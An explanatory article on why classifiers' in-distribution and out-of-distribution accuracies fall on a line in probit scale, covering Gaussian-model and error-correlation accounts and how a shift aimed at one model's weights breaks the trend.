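# How adversarially chosen distribution shifts break the linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

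## In-distribution accuracy, out-of-distribution accuracy and the line between them

When researchers test many machine-learning models on data like the training data and on data from a somewhat different source, then plot one accuracy against the other, the points often fall close to a straight line. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, makes it possible to predict a model's accuracy on the second dataset from its accuracy on the first. How reliable the prediction is depends on how the second dataset was created, especially whether someone chose it with the tested models in mind.

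A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers fit it to a training set of labelled examples, then measure its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly, on a test set of labelled examples not used in training. CIFAR-10, one of the most widely used datasets in the field, contains small colour images in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

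Both parts of CIFAR-10 came out of one collection procedure. Statisticians treat such a procedure as a probability distribution, here called D, that produces pairs of an image x and its label y. The in-distribution (ID) accuracy of a model f is its accuracy on fresh data from the distribution that supplied its training data:

acc_D(f) = the probability that f(x) = y when the pair (x, y) comes from D.

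Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the probability that a model correctly labels an example from a distribution D′ that has the same labels as the training distribution D but differs from it. The change from D to D′ is called a distribution shift. The shift can be slight, as with CIFAR-10.2, a second test set for CIFAR-10 collected by closely following the original procedure. People are about as accurate on re-collected test sets like this as on CIFAR-10, but models are less accurate on them, sometimes much less.

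Older theory leaves the relation between the two accuracies wide open. Its typical result is an inequality,

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d is a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. If d is 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy may have any OOD accuracy from 70% to 100%, and two models with identical ID accuracy may sit at opposite ends of that range. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, set bounds of this sort against measurements and found something far more orderly.

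### The scatter plot and the probit scale

For each pair of distributions, D and D′, they first train many models independently on samples from D, varying the architecture, training set size, random seed and optimisation algorithm. They then test every model on one test set from D and another from D′, and plot each model as a point with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that is equally accurate on both test sets would lie on the diagonal, y = x.

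Miller and colleagues plot both accuracies on axes scaled by the probit transform, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. The probit of an accuracy p is the point on a bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. They use this scale because accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, so a straight line in percentages can only hold over a limited range. A gain of five percentage points also removes half of a model's errors when it starts from 90%, but only a tenth when it starts from 50%. On the probit scale, the step from 90% to 95% has a length of 0.36, and the step from 50% to 55% a length of 0.13.

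A line on this scale has the form

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(f)) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(acc_D(f)) + offset.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the slope is 1 and the offset −0.40. Four models on that line would then have these accuracies:

| ID accuracy | ID accuracy in probits | OOD accuracy in probits | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.40 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 67% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.88 | 81% |
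| 95% | 1.64 | 1.24 | 89% |

The weakest model loses 16 percentage points and the strongest loses 6, but all four lose the same amount in probits. The choice of scale is partly empirical. Miller and colleagues found that their trends were substantially more precise when they scaled the axes by probit, or by the closely related logit (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), than when they left the axes unscaled.

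### How straight the lines are

Researchers had seen such lines before 2021, mostly for neural networks on re-collected versions of well-known test sets. The broad finding comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models and made some 100,000 test-set evaluations. They included older methods such as nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression as well as modern networks. The table shows some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy, in probits, that the fitted line accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit.

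| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | ImageNet-V2, a re-collection | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images, 2002–2013) | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
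| YCB-Objects (rendered household objects) | changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |

The old methods fell on the same line as the networks. So did models with other hyperparameters (the settings for size, regularisation and optimisation that developers fix before training), networks tested after every pass through the training data, and models trained on only 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. In each of the last three experiments, R² stayed at 0.99 for CIFAR-10.2. These changes move a classifier along the line without shifting the line itself. For example, a smaller training set lowers ID accuracy, and OOD accuracy falls by the amount the line predicts.

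Miller and colleagues conjectured that, for certain shifts, the fitted line gives the OOD accuracy of any model to within one percentage point, provided that the model is trained on data from D alone by empirical risk minimisation (minimising the average error on the training set). These shifts include those from CIFAR-10 to an earlier re-collection, CIFAR-10.1, and from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. They present their experiments as evidence for the conjecture but do not claim to have established it. The conjecture does not extend to every shift, since some in the same study showed a loose trend or none.

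### Below the diagonal, and above the line

The lines run below y = x. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet models on ImageNet against their accuracy on ImageNet-V2, and every model did worse on ImageNet-V2. The gap persists in newer models. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and captions, scores 81.3% on ImageNet and 70.6% on ImageNet-V2 after ordinary further training on ImageNet.

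Part of this loss comes from training on D, which favours patterns that happen to work better there than on D′. Miller and colleagues checked this with ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10, so their training did not favour the original images over the re-collected ones. Those models formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. The remaining gap suggests that the re-collected images are also somewhat harder for current methods.

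If ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy so well, a high OOD score alone is poor evidence that a model is robust. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second has the better OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate the two qualities they define effective robustness, the OOD accuracy that a model has beyond what the linear trend predicts from its ID accuracy:

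ρ(f) = acc_D′(f) − β(acc_D(f)).

Here β is the baseline, a line fit on the logit scale to standard models only and then converted back into accuracy. A model on the line has ρ = 0. Few of the 204 models in the testbed had ρ much above 0 on re-collected and similar datasets. The main exceptions among accurate models were trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set, and even their gains were small: 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for several trained on a billion Instagram images. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the line.

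Effective robustness can rise when a model gets worse. The model in the first table has accuracies of 90% and 81%. If, for each image, a coin flip determines whether to keep the model's answer or pick one of ten labels at random, ID accuracy falls to 50% and OOD accuracy to 45.5%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of 34% at that point, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of 11 points. Miller and colleagues describe this construction as a way to leave the trend. To guard against such cases, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes, and ask for a gain on both measures.

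### The trend in current models

Recent work on images mostly confirms the trend where models differ widely in ID accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on shifts of gradually increasing strength, still finds that ID and OOD accuracy are correlated. Its larger models also perform better under shift, but this is because they have better ID accuracy. When the analysis holds ID accuracy fixed, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy becomes negative (−0.358 in one family of vision transformers).

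Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, based on 3,000 vision transformers and eight shifted datasets. Their architectures spanned only 1.39 percentage points of ID accuracy on average, while OOD accuracy spanned 3.80 on average and as much as 11.85 on one shift. The narrow ID range partly explains this, since scatter of a point or two around a line hardly shows when models range from 30% to 95% accuracy but obscures the trend when they all lie within a point or two of each other. Scatter of that size is too small to explain a spread of nearly 12 points. The 3,000 models were also less independent than those studied in 2021, because Ho and colleagues extracted them from three large trained networks. Even so, ID accuracy is a weak guide for choosing among near-equal models.

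The trend also assumes that the labels stay the same. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), ID accuracy was the best predictor of how CIFAR-10 models did on corrupted images, but it predicted their transfer to new classes only weakly and inconsistently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image models on robustness, measured as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and found that models trained on images and text together did well under changes of domain, such as from photographs to sketches. That ratio does not fully remove the effect of ID accuracy, since it rises from 0.69 to 0.94 down the first table above even though all four models lie on a single line.

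Language models have no common training distribution D, because each developer trains on a different and very large body of text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they have no paired ID and OOD datasets and compare losses instead. A model's loss is higher when it gives less probability to the correct text. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints (snapshots of models during training), loss on general text predicted loss on test questions along a smooth curve, a shifted power law. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, but changing the model's size or replacing a transformer with Mamba, which has a quite different design, hardly moved it. This closely parallels the image results, though a regular relationship between losses does not guarantee one between accuracies.

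The nearest counterpart of CIFAR-10.2 for language is GSM1k, a newly written companion to the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) gives paired scores for many models. Llama-2-70B went from 53.8% on the old problems to 51.6% on the new ones, and Xwin-Math-7B went from 52.9% to 42.8%. Two models with nearly the same score on GSM8K ended about nine points apart on GSM1k, far outside the one-point band that Miller and colleagues conjectured for images. The paper found signs of overfitting to GSM8K in some model families and little or none in others. When models differ in their exposure to the old test, their scores on it no longer measure the same thing.

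Model rankings tend to change less than exact scores when a benchmark is altered. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing the questions lowered accuracy but largely preserved the order of the models. *MMBench-Live* (2026) reports a positive correlation between the scores of image-and-text models on an original benchmark and on its renewed version, and a stronger one after averaging over each model's different skills. Rankings agree less between unrelated benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the median rank correlation at 0.73, but warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

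Benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they aim at similar skills. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) suggests that the lack of a common training set explains much of this disagreement. Zhang et al. gave 61 models the same further training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, and the rankings agreed much more closely. The evidence therefore supports a broad tendency for language models that do better on one benchmark to do better on others, but accuracy across models from different developers has not yet been shown to follow a line as tight as the one in the image experiments.

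In almost all of these shifts, nobody selected the new data for the harm it would do to the models under test. The makers of CIFAR-10.2 copied an existing procedure, the satellite images changed because years passed, and the fog was the same for every model. The known theoretical account of the line also assumes that the data were not selected to harm the models. ImageNet-A, one of the eight datasets that Ho and colleagues used, is an exception because it consists of photographs that an earlier network had misclassified. What happens to the line when the person who chooses D′ knows the models and wants them to fail?

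## Why a shift chosen without regard to the models gives a straight line

Miller and colleagues explain in a few lines of algebra why a line appears when nobody makes a hostile choice of D′. They use artificial data simple enough that they can calculate the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies exactly. The data are meant to reproduce some of the behaviour seen with real photographs, not to describe the photographs themselves.

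### The Gaussian model

The model has two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, equally common in D and D′. An input x is a list of d numbers, or in other words a point in d-dimensional space. Under D, the inputs with label y follow a normal distribution centred on yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction:

x given y ~ N(yμ, σ²I).

The data therefore form two round clouds, one centred on the vector μ and the other on −μ. The shift from D to D′ moves the centres and changes the width of the clouds:

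μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers. An α below 1 brings the clouds closer together, and a γ above 1 makes them wider. The shift direction Δ is a vector of length 1, chosen uniformly at random from all directions in the d-dimensional space, and β sets how far the centres move along it.

The classifiers are linear. Each has a vector θ of d weights, multiplies every number in x by its weight and adds up the results to get θᵀx. It answers 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its ID accuracy follows in three steps:

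1. The answer is correct when yθᵀx is positive.
2. Because x is yμ plus normal noise, yθᵀx is itself normally distributed, with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.
3. A normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s is positive with probability Φ(m/s).

This gives

acc_D(θ) = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)).

The probit transform is the inverse of Φ, so a classifier's accuracy in probits is the ratio in the brackets, its signal strength divided by its noise strength. This makes the probit scale natural for this model.

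For the OOD accuracy, the same three steps apply with μ′ in place of μ and σ′ in place of σ:

acc_D′(θ) = Φ( (α/γ) × θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖) + (β/γσ) × θᵀΔ / ‖θ‖ ).

The ratio from the ID formula has reappeared inside the brackets. Taking probits of both sides gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) + (β/γσ) × (θ/‖θ‖)ᵀΔ.

This equation is exact for every classifier θ and every direction Δ. The first term on the right is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for all classifiers. The second term is the classifier's distance above or below that line. Since θ/‖θ‖ and Δ both have length 1, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, and this cosine is the only property of the classifier that affects this distance. A classifier with θ at right angles to Δ has a cosine of 0 and lies on the line.

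### Why a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed classifier

The next step relies on Δ being independent of θ. Suppose we fix θ and then draw Δ at random, with all directions equally likely. We can rotate the coordinate system so that θ points along the first axis without changing any probabilities. The cosine between θ and Δ is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. If someone had picked Δ after inspecting θ, the rotation argument would fail and the cosine could be anything from −1 to 1.

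The squares of the d coordinates of Δ add up to 1, and every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of a coordinate (its root mean square) is therefore 1/√d. In three dimensions this is 0.58, and a random direction often lies fairly close to a given one. In 100,000 dimensions it is 0.003, which corresponds to an angle of 89.8 degrees between Δ and that coordinate's axis.

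In d-dimensional space, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d, as proved in lecture notes from the University of Washington.

A typical size does not rule out exceptions, so the proof also needs a limit on how often a large cosine occurs. Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, gives a short argument. The directions whose cosine with a fixed vector is at least z form a cap on the sphere. The cap's share of the sphere is equal to the share of the solid ball taken up by the cone that joins the cap to the centre. For z up to about 0.7, that cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − z²), whose share of the volume is (1 − z²)^(d/2), and this is at most e^(−dz²/2). The bound itself holds for larger z too. Allowing for the matching cap on the opposite side gives

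probability that |cosine| > z ≤ 2e^(−dz²/2).

### Theorem 1 and the size of the scatter

To finish the proof, Miller and colleagues choose z so that the right-hand side equals a small probability δ, and put that z into the exact equation. The result is their Theorem 1. If Δ is independent of θ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ))| ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

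One simulation uses d = 100,000, σ = 10^(−1.5) (about 0.032), α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1, with μ of length 1. The slope is then 0.7 and the factor β/γσ is 15.8, so each class centre moves along Δ by almost 16 standard deviations of the noise. Only 0.003 of this movement affects a typical classifier, so its typical distance from the line is 15.8 × 0.003 = 0.05 probits. The theorem's bound for δ = 0.05 is 0.136 probits.

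For example, a model with 90% ID accuracy is at 1.28 probits. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of 0.7 × 1.28 = 0.90 probits, or 81.5%. The 95% bound ranges from 77.7% to 84.9%, but a typical deviation moves its accuracy only to 80% or 83%.

The scatter depends heavily on the dimension d. The next table changes only d, for the same model with 90% ID accuracy and a predicted OOD accuracy of 81.5%.

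| Dimension d | Typical deviation in probits | OOD accuracy one typical deviation below and above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.58 | 25% to 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 65% to 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 77% to 85% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 80% to 83% |

With 100 dimensions there would be no visible line at all, even though the direction is just as random.

A scatter plot contains many models, all evaluated under the same Δ. The theorem extends to N models through a union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each model has at most a δ/N probability of exceeding the bound, the probability that any of them does is at most δ. This changes log(2/δ) to log(2N/δ), which grows very slowly with N. In the simulation's settings, the 95% bound rises from 0.136 probits for one model to 0.23 for a thousand and 0.30 for a million.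 The models can be very similar, because the union bound requires only that each model be independent of Δ, not that the models be independent of one another.

A classifier trained only on samples from D meets this condition, because those samples carry no information about Δ. This is true whatever the architecture, regularisation or training set size, and changing these moved real CIFAR-10 models along their line without taking them off it. Extra training data from another source may carry information about Δ, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

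In the simulation, Miller and colleagues trained logistic and ridge regression, two standard linear methods. To obtain a wide range of accuracies, they varied the number of training examples from 30 to 100 and let each model use between 50 and 3,000 of the 100,000 coordinates. The points fell close to the predicted line. Nearest-neighbour and random-forest classifiers fell on it too, although they are not linear and the theorem does not cover them. Miller and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that a similar analysis might apply to these methods if their boundary between the classes is nearly flat in this setting.

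The theorem assumes not only that Δ is independent of the models but also that it is equally likely to point in any direction, which is surely not true of real shifts. Fog, for example, changes photographs in a particular way that many classifiers could happen to be sensitive to, even though whoever added the fog had never seen the classifiers. Choosing a shift without regard to the models removes one reason for a large cosine, but only the uniform distribution guarantees a small one. The theorem's line also always passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, whereas lines fitted to real data can have an offset.

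Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian model cannot predict which real datasets will show a line. They say the same of an earlier model by Recht and colleagues, which assigns each image a hardness and each classifier a skill. That model also gives straight lines in probits, but it is unclear what hardness would correspond to in a real photograph. The Gaussian model does specify how the data arise, so one can change an assumption and calculate the effect.

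### Models that make the same mistakes

A different explanation, from Mania and Sra (2020) in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It starts from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images right. If two models had accuracies of 70% and 80% and their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of images. For real pairs of ImageNet models, the share is about 25 percentage points higher than independent errors would give.

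Mania and Sra turn this into a condition on what they call the dominance probability, the probability that the less accurate of two models is right on an example that the more accurate one gets wrong. Their Assumption 1 is that, for every pair of models with acc_D(f_i) ≤ acc_D(f_j),

probability under D that f_i is right and f_j is wrong ≤ ζ,

for some small number ζ. For the pair above, independent errors would give 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. When ζ is 0, the better model gets right everything that the worse one does, and Mania and Sra call the set of models ordered.

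They also need the shift to be small in a particular sense. For any three models, an example falls into one of eight groups according to which of the three classify it correctly. Leave out the group that all three get right and the group that all three get wrong, since changes in these raise or lower all three OOD accuracies equally and cannot bend a line. For each of the other six groups A, the probabilities under D and D′ must satisfy

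(1 − δ₁) × D(A) − ν₁ ≤ D′(A) ≤ (1 + δ₂) × D(A) + ν₂.

The distributions are (δ₁, δ₂, ν₁, ν₂)-close if this holds for every group from every three models. δ₁ and δ₂ limit how much a group may shrink or grow in proportion to its size, and ν₁ and ν₂ allow a small additional absolute change. The two distributions can differ in every other way, so they can be close in this sense even when they are far apart by the usual measures.

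To see why the two conditions together force a line, take three ordered models with ID accuracies a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ a₃. Model 2 is right wherever Model 1 is right, so a₂ − a₁ is exactly the probability of the examples that Models 2 and 3 get right and Model 1 gets wrong. Likewise, a₃ − a₂ is the probability of the examples that only Model 3 gets right. Now change the distribution. If both groups grow or shrink by the same factor, and the other four stay empty, the two gaps in accuracy also change by that factor and the three points stay on one line. Closeness lets the two factors differ only by a limited amount, so the line can bend only slightly at Model 2. Mania and Sra's Proposition 1 limits the vertical distance from Model 2 to the line through the other two models to at most

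((δ₁ + δ₂)/2) × 2(a₃ − a₂)(a₂ − a₁)/(a₃ − a₁) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + (1 + max(a₃ − a₂, a₂ − a₁)/(a₃ − a₁)) × ν₂.

Distances here are in plain accuracy rather than probits. Suppose δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.2, ν₁ and ν₂ are both 0, and the outer models drop from 40% ID accuracy to 30% OOD and from 80% to 70%. An ordered model with 60% ID accuracy must then have an OOD accuracy between 46% and 54%.

Neither condition is enough alone. Mania and Sra show this with two constructed examples, each with three models:

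| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Distance of Model 2 from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy in both examples | 60% | 70% | 80% | |
| OOD accuracy, ordered models, large shift | 50% | 90% | 90% | 20 points |
| OOD accuracy, independent errors, small shift | 64.6% | 57.3% | 82.6% | 16.3 points |

The small shift in the last row is no larger than the shift measured from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. If the models had been ordered, the distance would have been at most 5.5 points by the proposition.

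### How well real models meet the conditions

Mania and Sra checked both conditions on models that earlier researchers had collected. Among 66 ImageNet models, every pair had a dominance probability below 0.09, and 76% of pairs were below 0.05. Among 30 CIFAR-10 models, every pair was below 0.08. The 66 ImageNet models define 274,560 groups of examples, and every group satisfies the closeness condition for ImageNet-V2 with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008.

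The resulting guarantees constrain the models only loosely. With those values and ζ = 0.05, models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% must lie within 4.2 points of some line. For a set of ordered models with accuracies from 21% to 83%, the general bound is about 11 points. The actual models stay within 4.4 points of a straight line in plain accuracy and within 1 point of one on the probit scale, so the bounds leave much of the regularity unexplained.

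The explanation is weaker still for CIFAR-10.1, the earlier re-collection of CIFAR-10, where the measured δ₂ is 1.7. Mania and Sra concede that this gives a poor guarantee but note that such a high value is needed only for groups that make up at most 3% of CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues later found an R² of 0.995 for this shift, one of the straightest lines in their study.

Mania and Sra leave open why models resemble one another, but newer evidence suggests that language models do so too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and reports that this happens more among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable, after correcting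 for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explain little of this trend, and switching to a different architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to reverse it. These measures are not dominance probabilities, so they do not directly test Assumption 1, but they make it more plausible for strong language models. A straight line would still require a sufficiently small shift.

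### What each account explains

The Gaussian model explains more about the line than Mania and Sra's argument does. It gives the slope, shows why the probit scale is the right one and predicts how the scatter shrinks as the dimension grows. Mania and Sra's argument gives no formula for the slope, and they suggest that the probit scale may work well by luck, because of how the models happen to fall within the bounds. They point out that a line with a single bend, in plain accuracy, fits the ImageNet models almost as well (an R² of 0.997, against 0.998 for the probit line).

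On the other hand, their argument applies to any classifier, any number of classes and any kind of data, and researchers can measure every quantity in it. But measuring closeness requires labelled data from D′ and every model's predictions on that data, which are enough to plot the accuracies directly. The conditions are therefore more useful for explaining a line after the fact than for predicting one.

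In the Gaussian model, classifiers can also lie near a line without making similar errors. Suppose two linear classifiers use separate coordinates of x. Their noise is independent, so their errors are too. If each is 80% accurate, the first is right and the second wrong on 16% of examples, well above anything Mania and Sra measured. Yet both are nearly at right angles to a random Δ and lie close to the line. Mania and Sra's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, at least in theory, and they say they do not know whether such cases exist in practice.

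A straight line also appears when models predict a number rather than a class. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, study models that pass each input through a layer of fixed random weights and fit only the final layer. The shift changes how the inputs vary but not the rule that links inputs to outputs. As the number of random weights grows, the average squared errors on D and D′ follow an exact straight line, provided that the fitted layer has more weights than there are training examples and no regularisation. With fewer weights than examples, the relation is clearly curved. The slope of the line is at least 1 for shifts that they define as hard and at most 1 for easy ones. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) reports a similar dependence on regularisation and model size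 for a related line, which describes how often two models disagree. Here too, the result is an average over random draws of the training data, the weights and the true rule, and nobody adapts the shift to those draws.

Mania and Sra's closeness condition has a role similar to that of a random direction or an independence assumption, though their argument uses neither. It compares D and D′ only on groups of examples defined by the models' own successes and failures, so the same two datasets can be close for one set of models and far apart for another. Mania and Sra began with 67 ImageNet models and left one out, an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, because 666 of the 12,870 groups it added broke the limits that all the others had satisfied. The ImageNet-V2 photographs were the same with or without that classifier, and nobody had collected them with it in mind. But someone who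 knew the models could choose D′ to enlarge the groups that one of them gets wrong.

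## How a shift aimed at one model breaks the line

In the Gaussian model, a person can make a particular classifier fail by controlling only the shift direction Δ. In the exact equation behind Theorem 1, a classifier's distance from the line is (β/γσ) × (θ/‖θ‖)ᵀΔ, however Δ was chosen. This distance can be large when Δ may depend on θ, and Miller and colleagues show how to choose such a Δ.

### Aiming Δ at one classifier

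They allow Δ to be any vector of length at most 1. The chooser picks a targeted model θ* and sets

Δ = c × θ*/‖θ*‖,

where c is a number between −1 and 1. Δ then points along the target's own weights, or directly against them if c is negative, so its inner product with θ*/‖θ*‖ is exactly c. The target's distance from the line is

(β/γσ) × c.

The dimension d does not appear in this expression, so a targeted shift does the same damage in a hundred dimensions as in a million.

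Miller and colleagues tested this by using one of the linear classifiers from their earlier simulation as θ*, setting c to −0.03 and keeping the other settings the same. The linear trend broke substantially, most for the targeted classifier. They point out that a shift of this form is the same as the Gaussian model of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model err) in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). For a linear classifier, the most harmful small change is the same for every input of a given class, a step directly against the weights, so altering each input separately amounts to moving the whole class.

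Miller and colleagues show the outcome only as a scatter plot, but their equation and settings let us calculate the effect on a model of any given accuracy. With β/γσ = 15.8 and c = −0.03, the target model's OOD accuracy changes by 15.8 × (−0.03) = −0.47 probits. If its ID accuracy is 90%, its OOD accuracy is 66% instead of the 81.5% that the line predicts, which is an effective robustness of −15 points. By the same calculation, its OOD accuracy would be 77% at c = −0.01, 50% at c = −0.057 and 25% at c = −0.1.

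The targeted shift is only 3% as long as the random one in the original simulation. It moves the class centres by 0.47 standard deviations of the noise and changes the target model's accuracy by 0.47 probits. The random shift moved the centres by almost 16 standard deviations but typically changed accuracy by only 0.05 probits.

Suppose the target uses 3,000 coordinates with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. The targeted shift moves the class means by less than 0.01 standard deviations along each coordinate. A random shift moves them by about 0.05, more than five times as far. But all 3,000 movements in the targeted shift hurt the target, while roughly half of the random movements help it and nearly cancel the ones that hurt.

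Such an alignment practically never happens by accident. According to the bound used to prove Theorem 1, a random direction in 100,000 dimensions has less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of moving a given model this far from the line.

Such a shift would also be hard to spot. Someone who must use a Δ of length 1, as in the theorem, can start with a random direction perpendicular to θ* and tilt it 1.7 degrees away from θ*. The target still loses 0.47 probits, while models unrelated to it show the usual small scatter. An observer who didn't know θ* would have no obvious reason to think anyone had picked this direction deliberately.

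### What happens to the other models

The same Δ applies to every model in the scatter plot. Miller and colleagues do not write out its effect on the untargeted ones, but it follows when their choice of Δ goes into the equation:

distance of θ from the line = (β/γσ) × c × (cosine between θ and θ*).

Each model moves in proportion to how closely its weights align with the target model's. The next table applies this formula, with c = −0.03, to five models that all have 90% ID accuracy.

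| Cosine with the targeted model | Distance from the line in probits | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the target itself) | −0.47 | 66% |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | 75% |
| 0.25 | −0.12 | 78% |
| 0 | 0 | 81.5% |
| −0.5 | +0.24 | 87% |

The last model gains from the shift because its weights partly oppose the target's. This is geometrically possible for two accurate classifiers but unlikely when both learn from the same data.

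Positive cosines are much more likely, which helps explain why the simulated shift disturbed the whole trend and not just one point. Each model in the simulation trained on an initial portion of the same fixed training set and used an initial portion of each input's coordinates. A simple linear classifier can illustrate how this overlap affects the cosine. Its weights are the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. If two such classifiers learn from the same examples but one uses only a quarter of the other's coordinates, they agree on every weight they share, and their cosine is about 0.5. This is only a rough guide to the simulation, because logistic and ridge regression do more than average the examples. Two classifiers that use entirely separate coordinates have a cosine of exactly 0, and a shift aimed at one does not affect the other.

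A targeted shift can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose the target has 90% ID accuracy and a second model, whose weights are at right angles to the target's, has 85%. Under a random shift, the line predicts 81.5% for the target and 77% for the second model, so their ranking is the same on D and D′. Under the targeted shift, the second model still gets 77%, but the target gets 66%. Any model with weights at right angles to the target's and ID accuracy above 73% would also beat the target. Someone who compared the two models only on D′ would conclude that the second was more robust, but the comparison shows only which model the shift was aimed at.

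Miller and colleagues say that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can become "highly non-linear" when an adversary picks Δ. The points here don't follow a curve that a change of axes could straighten, because the five models in the table have the same ID accuracy and five different OOD accuracies. No function of ID accuracy can predict all five. The prediction also requires each model's cosine with θ*, which can't be determined from ID accuracy.

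The cosine also matters for models that are not linear classifiers. For these models, the nearest equivalent of the weight vector is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) found with digits, faces and Android malware that an attack built on one model harms another more when the two models' gradients are better aligned. The harm also depended on how sensitive the second model was to small changes in its input.

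Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) show in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* how an attack on one model can lose its effect on another. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and both were over 98% accurate. Changes to the images designed to fool one model fooled the other more than 60% of the time. They then added an artificial clue by giving two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. Neither pixel is informative alone, so the linear model could not use the clue, but the quadratic model could use the pixels' product. Each model could still be fooled, but neither attack worked on the other model. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both.

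Two models with similar accuracy on D therefore won't necessarily fail together, since that depends on how much they rely on the same things.

### When every model loses accuracy and the line survives

A hostile shift does not always break the line. Suppose that the chooser ignores the individual models and attacks the signal that all of them use, by setting

Δ = −cμ

for some c between 0 and 1, with μ of length 1 as in the simulation. The new class centre is then μ′ = αμ − βcμ = (α − βc)μ. It lies in the same direction as before and has only changed in length, so the equation becomes

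Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) = ((α − βc)/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)).

No second term is left. Every linear classifier lies exactly on a line, with no scatter at all, but the slope is lower. The simulation's α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1 give a slope of 0.2 when c is 1, the largest value allowed:

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy on the original line (slope 0.7) | OOD accuracy under Δ = −μ (slope 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 57% |
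| 90% | 81.5% | 60% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 95% | 68% |

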